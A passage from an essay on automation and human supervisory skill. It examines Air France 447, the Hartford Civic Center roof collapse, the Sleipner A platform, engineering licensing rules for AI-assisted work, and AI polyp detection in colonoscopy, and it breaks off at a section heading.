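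The navigator, the radio operator and the flight engineer left the cockpit once machines could do their work. In cruise, much of the second pilot's work is checking the first pilot and the automation, which machines can't yet do well enough. The FAA has also become stricter about single-pilot flying, though on a much smaller scale. In September 2026 it announced an end to exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna business jets designed for two, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). Many exemption holders had broken the conditions. These jets also had about twice the accident rate of other Cessna jets flown by a single pilot, but because neither group had a second pilot, the comparison doesn't measure how much a second pilot improves safety.

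EASA has not given up on the idea. According to Gilbert, it foresees a "smart cockpit" that would reduce the pilot's workload and monitor their alertness. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards specific requirements for different uses of AI in aviation. Manufacturers would first have to show that the new cockpit makes flying safer, using data from normal flights with two pilots.

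## Air France Flight 447 and taking over when automation stops

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Its autopilot had disconnected less than four and a half minutes earlier. The airspeed readings had failed but were correct again after about a minute, and the engines and flight controls still worked. A common explanation is that the pilots had supervised the automation for so long that they had forgotten how to fly.

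The most detailed evidence is in the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, which investigates air accidents for France and does not assign blame. Searchers recovered both flight recorders from a depth of about 3,900 metres, so the investigators knew almost to the second what the aircraft did and what the pilots said.

### An aircraft that normally can't stall

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets its wings, is too steep. Lift increases with this angle up to a limit and then decreases, so a pilot who keeps pulling the nose up makes a stall worse. The remedy is to lower the nose, even if the aircraft is already losing height. If an aircraft is dropping fast enough, its angle of attack can be 40 degrees while its nose points only 15 degrees above the horizon. Flight 447's displays showed the pilots the angle of the nose but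 not the angle of attack. At a typical cruising speed, an A330's angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the level that triggers a stall warning.

Under the A330's usual control rules, called normal law, its fly-by-wire computers prevent a stall by limiting the angle of attack, even if the pilot holds the sidestick fully back. When the airspeed readings drop sharply or disagree too much, the computers switch to alternate law, which has a stall warning but doesn't limit the angle of attack. The stick still controls pitch in the same way, so a movement that was harmless before the switch can stall the aircraft. In the version of alternate law that applied on Flight 447, the stick also controlled roll more directly than usual.

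### From the disconnection to the impact

The flight was long enough to need three pilots. The captain, who had almost 11,000 flying hours, left to rest at about 2:02 (all times are UTC). The copilot in the right seat, who was 32 and had 2,936 hours, was flying and standing in for the captain. The copilot in the left seat, whose job was to monitor, had 6,547 hours. No regulation required airlines to train two copilots to work together without a captain.

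The pilots were active. At 2:06, the pilot flying warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence, and at about 2:08 the pilots turned the plane slightly left, probably to avoid storms on the radar.

At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic control of engine power did too. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure the air pressure from which the computers calculate airspeed. The pilot flying said "I have the controls". A gust had rolled the aircraft to the right, and he moved the stick to the left and back, which raised the nose. The stall warning sounded briefly twice. The airspeed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. At 2:10:16, the other copilot said they had lost the speeds, and then mentioned alternate law.

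The pilot flying moved the stick from side to side, almost as far as it would go, and within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees up. His colleague read out the warning messages in a disorganised way, noticed that they were climbing, and told him several times to descend. The pilot flying pushed the stick forward several times and the climb slowed, but the aircraft had already reached about 37,000 feet, 2,000 feet above its cruising altitude. At 2:10:36, the left airspeed display became correct again and read 223 knots, about 50 less than before the climb. By 2:10:49, he had controlled the roll and the nose was a little over 6 degrees up.

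Two seconds later the stall warning started again and lasted 54 seconds. The pilots applied full power, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The computers adjusted the tailplane to match his inputs, moving it from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute, and it stayed there until the end of the flight. About fifteen seconds after the warning began, all three airspeed displays were correct and read 185 knots. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. At 2:11:37, the other copilot said he was taking control, but the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying so.

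The captain came back at about 2:11:42. Within seconds, the recorded airspeeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with its nose up and an angle of attack over 40 degrees. At 2:12:02, both copilots said they had no valid displays. About fifteen seconds later, the pilot flying lowered the nose. The angle of attack decreased and the airspeeds became valid, which set off the stall warning again.

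At 2:13:32, he said they were about to reach 10,000 feet. Soon afterwards, both copilots moved their sticks at the same time. The ground proximity warnings started at 2:14:17, and the recordings stopped eleven seconds later, with the nose still 16 degrees up.

### Misleading cues

The stall warning stopped because the aircraft was flying too slowly for its computers to accept readings from the vanes that measure the angle of attack. The vanes are unreliable in very slow air, so to prevent false alarms the computers rejected their readings when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. This precaution is sensible on the ground, but in a deep stall it meant that the warning stopped when a pilot held the nose up and returned when he began to lower it. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have wrongly concluded that he should keep the nose up. The BEA found that the warning's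 return coincided with a nose-up input on two occasions, but that doesn't show the pilot was reasoning this way.

The icing probably also cut short the first two warnings. The angle that triggers the alarm depends on speed, and the falsely low speed readings raised that angle so far that the alarm stopped several seconds too early.

Crews also had some reason to distrust the warning. A 2004 Airbus bulletin listed an "undue stall warning" among the possible symptoms of false speed or altitude readings, but an Air France training briefing listed the stall warning as an aid in the same situation. In similar incidents, many pilots had noticed the warning and thought it inconsistent with what else they knew. The BEA also cites laboratory research in which people busy with a visual task failed to register alarms, so the crew may not have consciously heard the stall warning.

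The flight director's bars, which show a pilot how to steer, also came and went. They disappear when the computers have too few valid readings and return by themselves about a second after the readings recover. For ten seconds of the initial climb, they were set to a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. They came back at 2:10:47, set to 1,400 feet a minute, and remained for most of the next minute as the aircraft stalled. The procedure for unreliable airspeeds requires pilots to switch the flight director off, but this crew never did. The recorders can't show whether the pilot flying was looking at the bars or following them.

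He may also have thought they were flying too fast. An arrow beside the airspeed shows the speed predicted for ten seconds ahead. According to the BEA's reconstruction, it indicated acceleration around the time the long stall warning started, because the thawing probe had made the measured speed jump. A stalling wing also shakes the aircraft. Six months earlier, Airbus had told airlines that pilots could confuse this with the shaking caused by excessive speed, but it did not add that its fly-by-wire aircraft don't shake at high speed. Full power fits a response to a stall, but by 2:12:02 the levers were at idle, which fits a fear of overspeed, so the thrust settings don't settle what the crew believed.

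### Had the crew forgotten how to fly?

The first half-minute is the strongest evidence for this. The pilot flying overcorrected in roll, much as Bainbridge said beginners and rusty experts do, and pulled the aircraft into an unnecessary climb. In a BEA simulation with no input on the stick, the aircraft kept rolling gradually, but its pitch and altitude changed very little.

The BEA studied thirteen earlier flights on which A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeeds in cruise, and all of the crews had kept the aircraft under control. The autopilot disconnected on all thirteen flights, and the stall warning sounded on nine. As far as the BEA could tell, none of the crews carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeeds, and four did not correctly identify the problem. They still stayed within about a thousand feet of their altitude, apart from five deliberate descents.

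So crews often failed to recognise the problem but rarely lost control. The BEA chose these thirteen flights because they had enough data, so they are not a random sample. A fourteenth, by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, was more like Flight 447. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, but they responded by pushing the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. Nearly all the pilots who set off a stall warning in the NASA simulator study also lowered the nose, so years of supervising an autopilot don't necessarily remove this response.

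The two copilots may never have learned to fly with unreliable airspeeds or recover from a stall at cruising altitude, rather than having forgotten how. The BEA's training records list no such exercise for either of them. Their stall training had been at low altitude, when they qualified on a smaller Airbus, the A320, and neither the extra A330 course nor the regular refresher training repeated it. An Airbus training manual described training in recovery from unusual attitudes as superfluous, because the aircraft had protections against them. The captain had practised a stall at 33,000 feet when he qualified on an older Airbus, and had studied flight at 35,000 feet in a simulator in 1997, but he was out of the cockpit when the aircraft stalled.

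All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeeds once in the previous fifteen months. In the exercise, the airspeed readings failed shortly after take-off, the aircraft stayed in normal law and no alarm sounded. Air France pilots told the BEA that the failure came as little or no surprise. On Flight 447, the readings failed unexpectedly at high altitude, with several alarms and without the protections of normal law. Airbus had also told Air France in 2008 that crews should carry out the emergency steps from memory only if safety was at risk, and that it was not at risk in cruise.

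The pilot flying may also have been out of practice. He had made only one landing in the previous thirty days, and an internal Air France review in 2006 found that long-haul pilots' flying skills were sometimes weak. But nobody had measured his hand-flying beforehand, so we can't tell how much skill he had lost. He brought the roll under control within 45 seconds, which suggests he had kept some of that skill.

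### Which of the four faults the evidence supports

The crew had clearly lost track of the aircraft's state. There is also good evidence that they lacked a skill, but it points more to missing training than to skills lost through disuse. There is much less evidence that they weren't paying attention. They noticed the loss of airspeed readings within seconds, and the BEA heard no sign of drowsiness on the voice recording, though it couldn't properly assess their fatigue because it didn't know how they had slept in Rio. The evidence that they deferred to the automation is also weak. The pilot flying may have followed the flight director, but the crew did not defer to the stall warning.

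Surprise made all of this harder. The BEA argues that a crew can respond automatically to a sudden failure only if they have rehearsed the response, and that otherwise they have to rebuild their understanding of the situation while flying the aircraft. This fits the abrupt stick movements and the muddled reading of the messages. It explains the fourth minute less well, and the other crews had mostly coped with similar surprises. The out-of-the-loop problem may also have slowed the crew, but the BEA had no comparison crew that had been flying by hand, so its evidence can't separate the effect of being out of the loop from the effect of surprise.

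The pilots had an independent check on their airspeed, because a given nose angle and engine power produce a predictable speed in level flight, and the nose angle display doesn't depend on the Pitot probes. In the procedure for unreliable airspeeds, pilots use this relationship and hold the nose at about 5 degrees in cruise. Later, a raised nose, high power and a rapid loss of height together indicated a stall. To make a meaningful judgement, the crew had to recognise these patterns within seconds, which they had never practised at that altitude.

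### Changes to sensors and training

Air France knew before the crash that the probes were a problem. Between May 2008 and March 2009, its A330 and A340 crews filed nine reports of unreliable airspeeds in cruise, and after the crash the airline found six more incidents in its flight data. Airbus first told Air France that a newer probe was unlikely to cope better with ice crystals, but said in April 2009 that it seemed to perform significantly better. Air France decided that month to replace the probes on all its long-haul Airbuses. The first new ones arrived six days before the crash, but Flight 447 still had the old model. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) cites the agency's earlier finding that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002.

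According to AP, the crash led to changes in airspeed sensor regulations and in pilot training. The BEA made 41 recommendations on subjects including training, simulators, cockpit design, the captain's relief and the supervision of airlines. Simulators could reproduce the approach to a stall but not a fully developed one, for which their makers had no flight data. An international working group was already calling for more realistic simulators, and for stall training that continued throughout a pilot's career and took trainees by surprise.

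Flight 447 and the Colgan Air crash of February 2009 both contributed to these reforms. After the Colgan crash, US investigators recommended simulators that could train pilots to recover from full stalls. The FAA's 2013 rule on simulator training came after both crashes. Surprising trainees is harder, because they soon hear about new scenarios from each other.

### The court rulings

In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. The Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas reports in *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025) that the court found imprudence and negligence but no certain causal link to the crash. Bir (2026) notes in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* that the companies were still liable under civil law. Prosecutors had asked for the acquittal but later appealed it, and in November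 2025 they asked the appeal court to convict.

The Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and fined each the maximum of €225,000. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". The court found that Airbus had underestimated the seriousness of the sensor problems and failed to inform airlines' crews properly, and that Air France had not trained its pilots for such a failure or informed them adequately. It did not rule out errors by the pilots but found them insufficiently prepared, and the presiding judge said nothing could be held against them.

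The two courts disagreed about causation, and the evidence from the thirteen earlier flights is mixed. It suggests that crews generally didn't know how to handle this failure, which supports the case against the companies. But it also shows that crews could survive the failure without following the procedure, so it is hard to be certain that better training would have saved this flight. The appeal court's ruling settles for now who was legally responsible for preparing the pilots, but it is not evidence of whether they had lost a skill. According to AP, both companies said they would appeal, with Airbus going to France's highest court.

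## How architects and structural engineers came to rely on drawings and computer models

Architects and engineers moved away from working directly with building materials centuries before machines started making decisions for them. Unlike a pilot supervising an autopilot, an engineer working from a drawing or computer model still chooses the size of each beam, but bases that choice on a simplified description of the building. If the description leaves out something the building depends on, even an attentive, practised engineer in full control can be wrong.

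### From the building site to the computer model

The master builder of a medieval cathedral worked on the site and settled many details as the walls rose, often by drawing them at full size for the masons to cut. In fifteenth-century Italy, Leon Battista Alberti argued that the architect should finish the design in drawings and models, and that the builders should carry it out unchanged. Carpo (2023), in *A short but believable history of the digital turn in architecture*, calls this design by notation and says that Western architects have favoured it since the Renaissance.

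When architects began to rely on drawings, they stopped working with stone themselves and making the daily decisions on site. They could now change a building for the cost of paper, run several projects at once, and claim the design as their own. The masons kept the knowledge of stone.

Computers were of almost no use to architects at first because, as Carpo explains, pictures turned into numbers made files too large for the machines of the 1960s. Sketchpad, developed at MIT around 1963, let people move simple shapes on a screen with a light pen. A few years later, also at MIT, Nicholas Negroponte wrote a program meant to replace architects by taking the building's user through multiple-choice menus. It never worked, and in 1970 he published examples of its failures.

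Architects began using computers once machines that could produce drawings became affordable. AutoCAD, drafting software for personal computers, came out in December 1982, and by the early 1990s designers were using such programs to make drawings. They no longer redrew plans slowly in pencil, a process that had made somebody look at every wall again. Digital drawings were quick to copy, find and correct, and could include curves that were nearly impossible to draw by hand. Frank Gehry used CATIA, software from a French aircraft manufacturer, to build a giant fish above the beach in Barcelona in 1992.

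When architects drafted walls as pairs of lines, they had to make separate drawings agree with each other. In building information modelling (BIM), a wall is an entry in a shared database that records its thickness, material and position, and the software generates plans and sections from that entry. A change made once appears in every drawing, and designers and contractors work from the same information. Reconciling separate drawings was tedious, but it helped catch errors. If two people had drawn the same wall differently, they knew that one of them was wrong. A mistake in a shared model appears consistently in every drawing, so comparing the drawings doesn't reveal it.

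By 2026, some tools also proposed the design. The American Institute of Architects' *Guidance for the Responsible Use of AI by Architecture and Design Firms* (2025) lists generating concepts, drafting specifications, summarising building codes and modelling energy use, cost and risk as uses of AI. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a letter to licence holders, mentions a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses. Designers who use these tools work faster and can compare more options. But they no longer make some of the choices, so they take on a supervisory role for the first time in this history.

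### What architects lost and gained

In *The Death of Drawing*, Scheer argues that architects lost something valuable when software replaced drawing. He argues that drawing shaped how they thought and put them at the centre of design and construction. A drawing represents an idea, while BIM and computational design simulate how the building will behave, so people start to judge designs mainly by their performance. In his view, the human body also stops being the common ground between designing a building and experiencing it, and architects lose some of their authority over projects when software shares information automatically.

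Carpo judges digital tools by "what we could not do without them". He thinks the curved buildings of the 1990s drew attention away from a more important gain, which is that a machine working directly from a digital script can make a hundred different parts at no more cost than a hundred identical ones. He argues that when parts are made this way, standardisation no longer saves money and only restricts the designer's choices. He is less enthusiastic about BIM, which he describes as corporate software that the construction industry and some government bodies welcomed but creative professions and academics often reviled.

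Scheer and Carpo mostly discuss different effects, and an architect can gain new shapes and lose control of the project at the same time. Part of the loss Scheer describes is a loss of authority. This matters for oversight, because people need authority to get a wrong result changed, but losing it doesn't show that architects understand buildings less well. Neither argument rests on a test of whether people who design on screen miss errors that people who draw by hand would catch. Structural engineering offers better evidence, because misunderstood structures sometimes fall down and investigators then work out why.

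### The Hartford Civic Center roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut fell 83 feet to the arena floor at 4:19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, during the largest snowstorm in the five years it had stood. The building was empty, but about 5,000 people had watched basketball there a few hours earlier. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) draws heavily on the report by Lev Zetlin Associates (LZA), the consultants who investigated the collapse for the city.

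The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars that can cover a large area with few supports. It measured 300 by 360 feet and rested on four legs set in from its edges. Diagonal bars joined two horizontal grids, one 21 feet above the other. Where such a roof sags between its supports, the load squeezes the bars in the top grid lengthwise. These bars were 30 feet long, and smaller diagonals were supposed to hold each one steady at its midpoint.

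The structural engineers, Fraoli, Blum and Yesselman, had proposed this unusual design to save money. A student case study at Penn State reports an estimated saving of $500,000 from their computer-based design. Because the design was new, they checked it with the most advanced software available. Their model included the top and bottom layers and the main diagonals, but it left out the smaller bars meant to brace the top layer and placed the roof's weight only at the main joints. The engineers had therefore assumed the bracing worked without testing it in the model. LZA concluded that a model with the smaller bars and the loads at the midpoints would have revealed the instability.

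### How a brace changes the strength of a bar

A long, thin bar under compression usually fails by buckling, which means that it suddenly bows sideways at a load well below what would crush the steel. The eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler worked out when this happens to an ideal straight bar whose ends are free to turn:

P = π²EI / L²

P is the load at which the bar buckles, E is the stiffness of the material, and I measures how far the bar's cross-section spreads out from its centre. L is the distance between the points where something stops the bar from moving sideways. The formula divides by the square of L, so a firm brace at the midpoint, which halves L, quadruples the buckling load.

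Each bar at Hartford was made of four L-shaped pieces of steel arranged in a cross. For classroom exercises, Martin and Delatte suggest pieces with legs 127 mm long and 8 mm thick. With a 19 mm gap between the pieces, I is about 28 million mm⁴, and E for steel is about 200,000 newtons per square millimetre. Without a brace along the bar's 30 feet (9,140 mm), the formula gives a buckling load of about 660,000 newtons, or the weight of 67 tonnes. With a brace every 15 feet, it gives 268 tonnes. A bar of ordinary structural steel this size would start to yield at around 200 tonnes, so in practice the brace would make it at most about three times as strong. An engineer who counted on a missing brace would still badly overestimate the bar's strength.

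LZA found that the top bars along the edges had no brace at their midpoints, although the specification called for one every 15 feet. The interior bars had two braces at each midpoint, but both lay in the same plane as the bar, so they stopped it from bowing in only one direction. It could still bow in the other over the full 30 feet, and a bar buckles in whichever direction is weaker. The connections were also flexible, so even the working braces acted more like springs than firm supports.

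According to LZA, the top bars along the east and west edges were overloaded by 852%, those along the north and south edges by 213%, and the interior bars running east to west by 72%. Missing braces alone can't account for the worst of these figures, since by Euler's formula they could reduce a bar's buckling strength by a factor of four at most. Posts standing on the midpoints of some edge bars also bent them, which the engineers hadn't designed them for. The frame weighed 23 pounds per square foot instead of the 18 they had assumed. On the day of the collapse, the roof was carrying 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half the load it should have been able to bear.

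### Why nobody acted on the measurements

The engineers heard about problems with the frame several times. Workers assembled it on the ground, where an inspection agency found that some joints had moved too far out of position. After jacks lifted the frame onto its legs, it sagged twice as much as the computer analysis had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected. In a column on the ethics of the case, Tara Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), writes that the engineers also pointed to simplifying assumptions in the calculations.

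Their answer was plausible because every structural model is a simplification. But if the frame deformed in proportion to its load, its extra weight would explain a sag only about 28% larger than predicted. Most of the remaining difference had to come from the frame being much less stiff than the model. The engineers had reason to find out which simplification was responsible, but they stopped looking because they already knew the model was simplified.

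A subcontractor then found that the panels around the edge of the roof wouldn't fit. The project manager told him to deal with it or be responsible for delays, so he cut some of the supports and remade others. A construction photograph shows two of the top bars bowed. After the roof was finished, a member of the public told the engineers that he thought the sag was unsafe, but the engineers and the contractor assured the city that everything was fine. A newspaper reported after the collapse that ironworkers had vowed never to enter the completed building, though hindsight may have influenced what they remembered. Penn State also reports that the wreckage contained steel cables strung through the weakest parts of the frame. All the contractors denied installing them, and some people suspected that somebody had used them to pull the frame back into shape.

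The Hartford engineers were in a good position to make a meaningful judgement because the measured sag gave them an independent check on the computer model, and they had five years to act on it. But they trusted the model over the measurement. This resembles automation bias, although they were deferring to their own assumptions as much as to a machine.

Somebody else might have overruled them, but responsibility was split among five subcontracts. The architect recommended hiring a structural engineer to oversee construction. The construction manager refused, saying it was a waste of money and that he would inspect the project himself. Hartford usually required an independent review of designs on this scale, but according to Penn State the requirement applied only to private developers, and the city owned the arena.

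### Rival explanations of the collapse

LZA thought the top bars had buckled sideways, but a second firm, Loomis and Loomis, thought bars under compression had twisted first. Cross-shaped bars twist easily, and designers often overlook this kind of buckling because it is uncommon. The firm estimated that a snow load of 12 to 15 pounds per square foot was enough to bring down the roof. The actual load was 14 to 19 pounds per square foot. Hannskarl Bandel, who investigated for the architect's insurance company, blamed a faulty weld between the scoreboard and the roof. The design engineers also disputed LZA's findings.

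LZA and Loomis agreed that the design had gross errors and that the roof began failing the day it was finished. If Loomis was right about the twisting, the missing braces were a real weakness but perhaps not the one that started the collapse. Bandel blamed a faulty weld, which conflicts with all the other investigators' explanations and wouldn't explain why the frame had sagged twice as far as predicted before workers installed the roof deck. The parties settled out of court after six years, so no judge tested these accounts against each other.

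The engineer Henry Petroski, whom Martin and Delatte quote, argued that computers let designers make every part as light as the rules permit, whereas people who calculated by hand generally settled for something heavier and probably safer. That may be true of computer-aided design in general, but Hartford is a poor example, because no ordinary safety margin would cover a bar overloaded by 852%. The space frame itself was not a mistake either, since LZA called it a valid and safe type of structure and many others are still standing.

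### The Sleipner A platform

Engineers on the Sleipner A gas platform had a much more elaborate checking procedure, and it failed too. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, describe the platform's base as a cluster of 24 concrete cells, 110 metres high, which had to float in a Norwegian fjord before its final journey to the North Sea. Small triangular shafts between the cells, called tricells, filled with water, so their walls had to withstand its pressure. Walls that were too thick would have stopped the base from floating, so the designers worked with low safety factors. They specified outer walls 490 mm thick instead of 500, which suggests they believed their calculations were very precise.

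On 23 August 1991, crews were lowering the base into the fjord to prepare it for the deck when a tricell wall failed. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), workers heard a loud bang, and the structure sank within 18 minutes. Nobody was hurt, but the loss totaled about $700 million.

The designers had used finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into small pieces, in this case 23,000, and calculates approximately how forces pass between them. Statoil, which operated the gas field, found that the shear forces in the analysis were only 53% of the correct values in the area that failed. Shear is the force that tends to make one slice of a wall slide past the next. The designers had also greatly overestimated how much shear the wall could withstand and had arranged the steel reinforcement in the corners badly.

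The software checked several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads and identified the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. It left out the ends of the tricell walls because the calculated force there was too low and the calculated strength too high. An engineer could have checked every listed location perfectly without looking at the wall that broke. The procedure made automation bias almost inevitable because the software determined where engineers looked, even though the hand checks used separate arithmetic. Expensive and very formal quality assurance also missed the errors.

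### What hand calculation showed

After the accident, Collins and Vecchio calculated that the wall would fail under 62 metres of water, close to the estimated 65 metres at which it failed. They used a better computer program for reinforced concrete, so their result doesn't show that simple arithmetic could have predicted the depth.

Simple arithmetic could, however, have given the shear force. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), published by an association for engineering simulation, works through a simplified tricell. Water presses evenly on a wall held at both ends, so each end must carry half the load. The wall spans 5 metres, so each metre of its height has an area of 5 square metres. Under 65 metres of water, the pressure is about 65 tonnes per square metre and the total load on that area is about 325 tonnes, so each end carries roughly 160 tonnes. An analysis that found only 53%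 of this force would give about 85 tonnes. The calculation takes a few minutes and doesn't require the engineer to know how stiff the concrete is.

The same example shows how an engineer can get a wrong answer from a program that works correctly. An engineer can calculate the shear force from a finite element model in more than one way. Using the forces at the points where the pieces join gives the exact value. Adding up the stresses on either side of the critical section gives answers that differ by about a fifth of the true value even when the model is divided most finely, and a coarse division can give a force in the wrong direction. An engineer who has also done the calculation by hand can tell which answer is correct.

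Calculating the force correctly might not have saved the platform. The NAFEMS article says the hand results are perfectly adequate for designing the wall, but an engineer also needed a correct estimate of the wall's strength. Collins and colleagues report that the Norwegian design code predicted failure at 120 metres of water. The required safety factor called for only 105 metres, so it seems someone with the correct force and the official formula could have approved the wall anyway. Statoil's investigators also said that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. The hand calculation would mainly have been useful as a warning, since a result nearly twice the computer's figure would have drawn attention to that joint, although the engineers at Hartford ignored a warning of about the same size.

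The cause of the Sleipner sinking is better established than the cause at Hartford. The builder, Norwegian Contractors, reached the same main conclusion in its own inquiry. According to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), a full-scale trial of eight test sections then confirmed it.

The lost gas production was costing perhaps $1 million a day, and correcting the software would take a long time, so the engineers designed the replacement with the slide-rule methods that had produced the first platforms of this type twenty years earlier. By the time the new computer results were available, they had designed the whole structure by hand and most of it was standing. The deck was successfully installed in April 1993.

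Statoil could choose this option because engineers still knew the older methods. After another twenty years of relying on software, the profession might have had nobody left who had done the work by hand, as Bainbridge described. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), a conference paper, recommended that teaching put renewed emphasis on basic structural mechanics.

### Independent review, rough calculation and the seal

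An independent reviewer is most useful when they start from the building. If they accept the designer's model and check only what follows from it, they will probably repeat its omissions. LZA thought a second opinion would probably have exposed the errors at Hartford. At Sleipner, Statoil found few independent evaluations of the main computer analysis, although the rest of the engineering was based on it. Reviewers who build their own model, even a crude one, provide the kind of separate evidence that programmers get from test suites.

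Rough calculation takes less work, and the designer can do it alone. Collins and colleagues say that simple hand calculations can provide most of the important quantities for any structure, however complex, and that engineers should always do them. A rough figure is enough to catch an error of a factor of two, but not one of 5%. It also covers only the failures the engineer thinks to check, so it might not have exposed the twisting that Loomis blamed for the Hartford collapse.

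The third safeguard is a legal duty attached to the drawings. In the United States, many building projects need plans signed and sealed by a licensed engineer or architect. An engineer who seals a plan must have been in "responsible charge" of the work. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion by the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, quotes the society's definition of this term, which requires the engineer to be actively engaged from conception to completion. Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them does not count. State rules have legal force. One of them, quoted in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) from North Carolina's licensing board, requires the engineer to have the authority to change or reject both unfinished and final work, and to be able to answer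 questions about the engineering decisions.

This rule comes close to requiring meaningful judgement. Someone who took part in the design has a basis for their own opinion of it, and having authority over the work before it is finished lets them change it in time. But the rule would not have prevented the collapse at Hartford, where the engineers who dismissed the measurements had designed the roof themselves. It stops people from approving work they had no part in, so it is more relevant to AI than to either of these accidents.

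### Applying the rule to AI

In 1990, the NSPE's ethics board decided that engineers could ethically seal documents that they or people under their direction had prepared with computer-assisted design software. The board already expected AI, and warned that engineers might use design software as a "crutch or substitute for judgement". ASCE (2024) later declared that AI cannot replace the professional judgement of a licensed engineer.

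The AI opinion was one of five new cases announced in the newsletter PE Matters (2025). It concerns a fictional Engineer A, whose mentor used to review their work but has just retired. Engineer A uses one AI tool to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and another, which is new to them, to draft plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. They check the report's key facts against journal articles but only skim the plans. The client finds that the plans contain misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations.

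The board ruled that Engineer A had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans, so sealing them was unethical. It said AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people. It accepted that the report had remained under Engineer A's direction and control. But it objected that Engineer A had given the client's private information to the AI tool without permission and had left out technical citations. Engineers have no general duty to tell clients that they used AI, though the board encouraged them to.

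The two rulings are slightly hard to reconcile with the society's definition. If reviewing a finished document is not responsible charge, carefully checking the report afterwards shouldn't have been enough either. The likely explanation is that Engineer A had gathered the information, refined the prompts and observed the site for over a year, and so had other grounds for judging the text. The board didn't say how much of this involvement a set of plans would require.

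The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors set a more definite standard in July 2025. Engineers who use AI must be able to reproduce its output without any AI program. They should also give it only data they have verified, keep detailed records, and not use it for work in which they aren't already competent. This standard addresses the lack of skill directly, because engineers are not supposed to approve work they could not have done themselves. But the guidelines don't require anyone to actually reproduce a result, or specify how the board would test whether an engineer could. An engineer's competence comes from education and experience, and both may be many years old.

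The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which brings together the US licensing boards, adopted a position statement in 2025 that says licensed professionals must independently check AI output before using it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licence holders in January 2026 but pointed out that it was not part of Idaho law.

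The AIA's guidance for architects is less strict. Under it, architects remain accountable for everything they produce, and qualified professionals must review and validate all AI output, but it doesn't require the check to be independent of the tool. It also advises firms to charge for results instead of hours, so that they keep the savings from AI. A firm paid this way would bear the cost of every hour its staff spend checking. British surveyors have a more formal standard. Sensors and Systems' *RICS releases first global standard for responsible use of AI in surveying* (2025) reports that the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors would apply its new rules to all members from 9 March 2026.

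Most of this guidance is about people who are already qualified. The Royal Architectural Institute of Canada (RAIC) adds that students and interns must still develop core skills and judgement through mentoring and practice as AI changes how firms work. The NSPE opinion compares directing an AI tool to directing an engineering intern, whose suggestions the engineer should question before accepting. This is a sensible way to treat the tool, but interns become engineers by doing the work that the tool would take over.

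## Colonoscopy after AI detection was introduced

Doctors who perform colonoscopies are among the few supervisors, besides pilots, whose unaided performance researchers have measured both before and after a machine began to help. They pass a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraw it while watching a screen for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and doctors can usually remove them during the procedure. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, doctors miss 20 to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, and a higher share of flat or very small ones.

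Nobody can count the adenomas missed in an ordinary examination, so hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. The measure is crude because a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three scores the same as one who finds all four. But *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes a strong association between higher detection rates and fewer later bowel cancers and deaths.

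### What the AI took over

Detection software analyses the live picture and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and sometimes also plays a sound. Its developers train it on large collections of labelled images and video. The doctor decides whether the marked spot is a polyp and whether to remove it.

Only part of the job has become supervisory. Doctors may get less practice at searching the image for polyps, but they still steer the camera, choose how long to look at each stretch of bowel, and can spot polyps that the software hasn't marked. The software can't mark a growth hidden behind a fold unless the doctor moves the camera to show it.

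The AI seems to help with that search. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, it raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. But many of the extra detections are tiny adenomas, and doctors using AI also remove more harmless polyps. No randomised trial has yet shown that the AI prevents cancers or deaths.

### The Polish study

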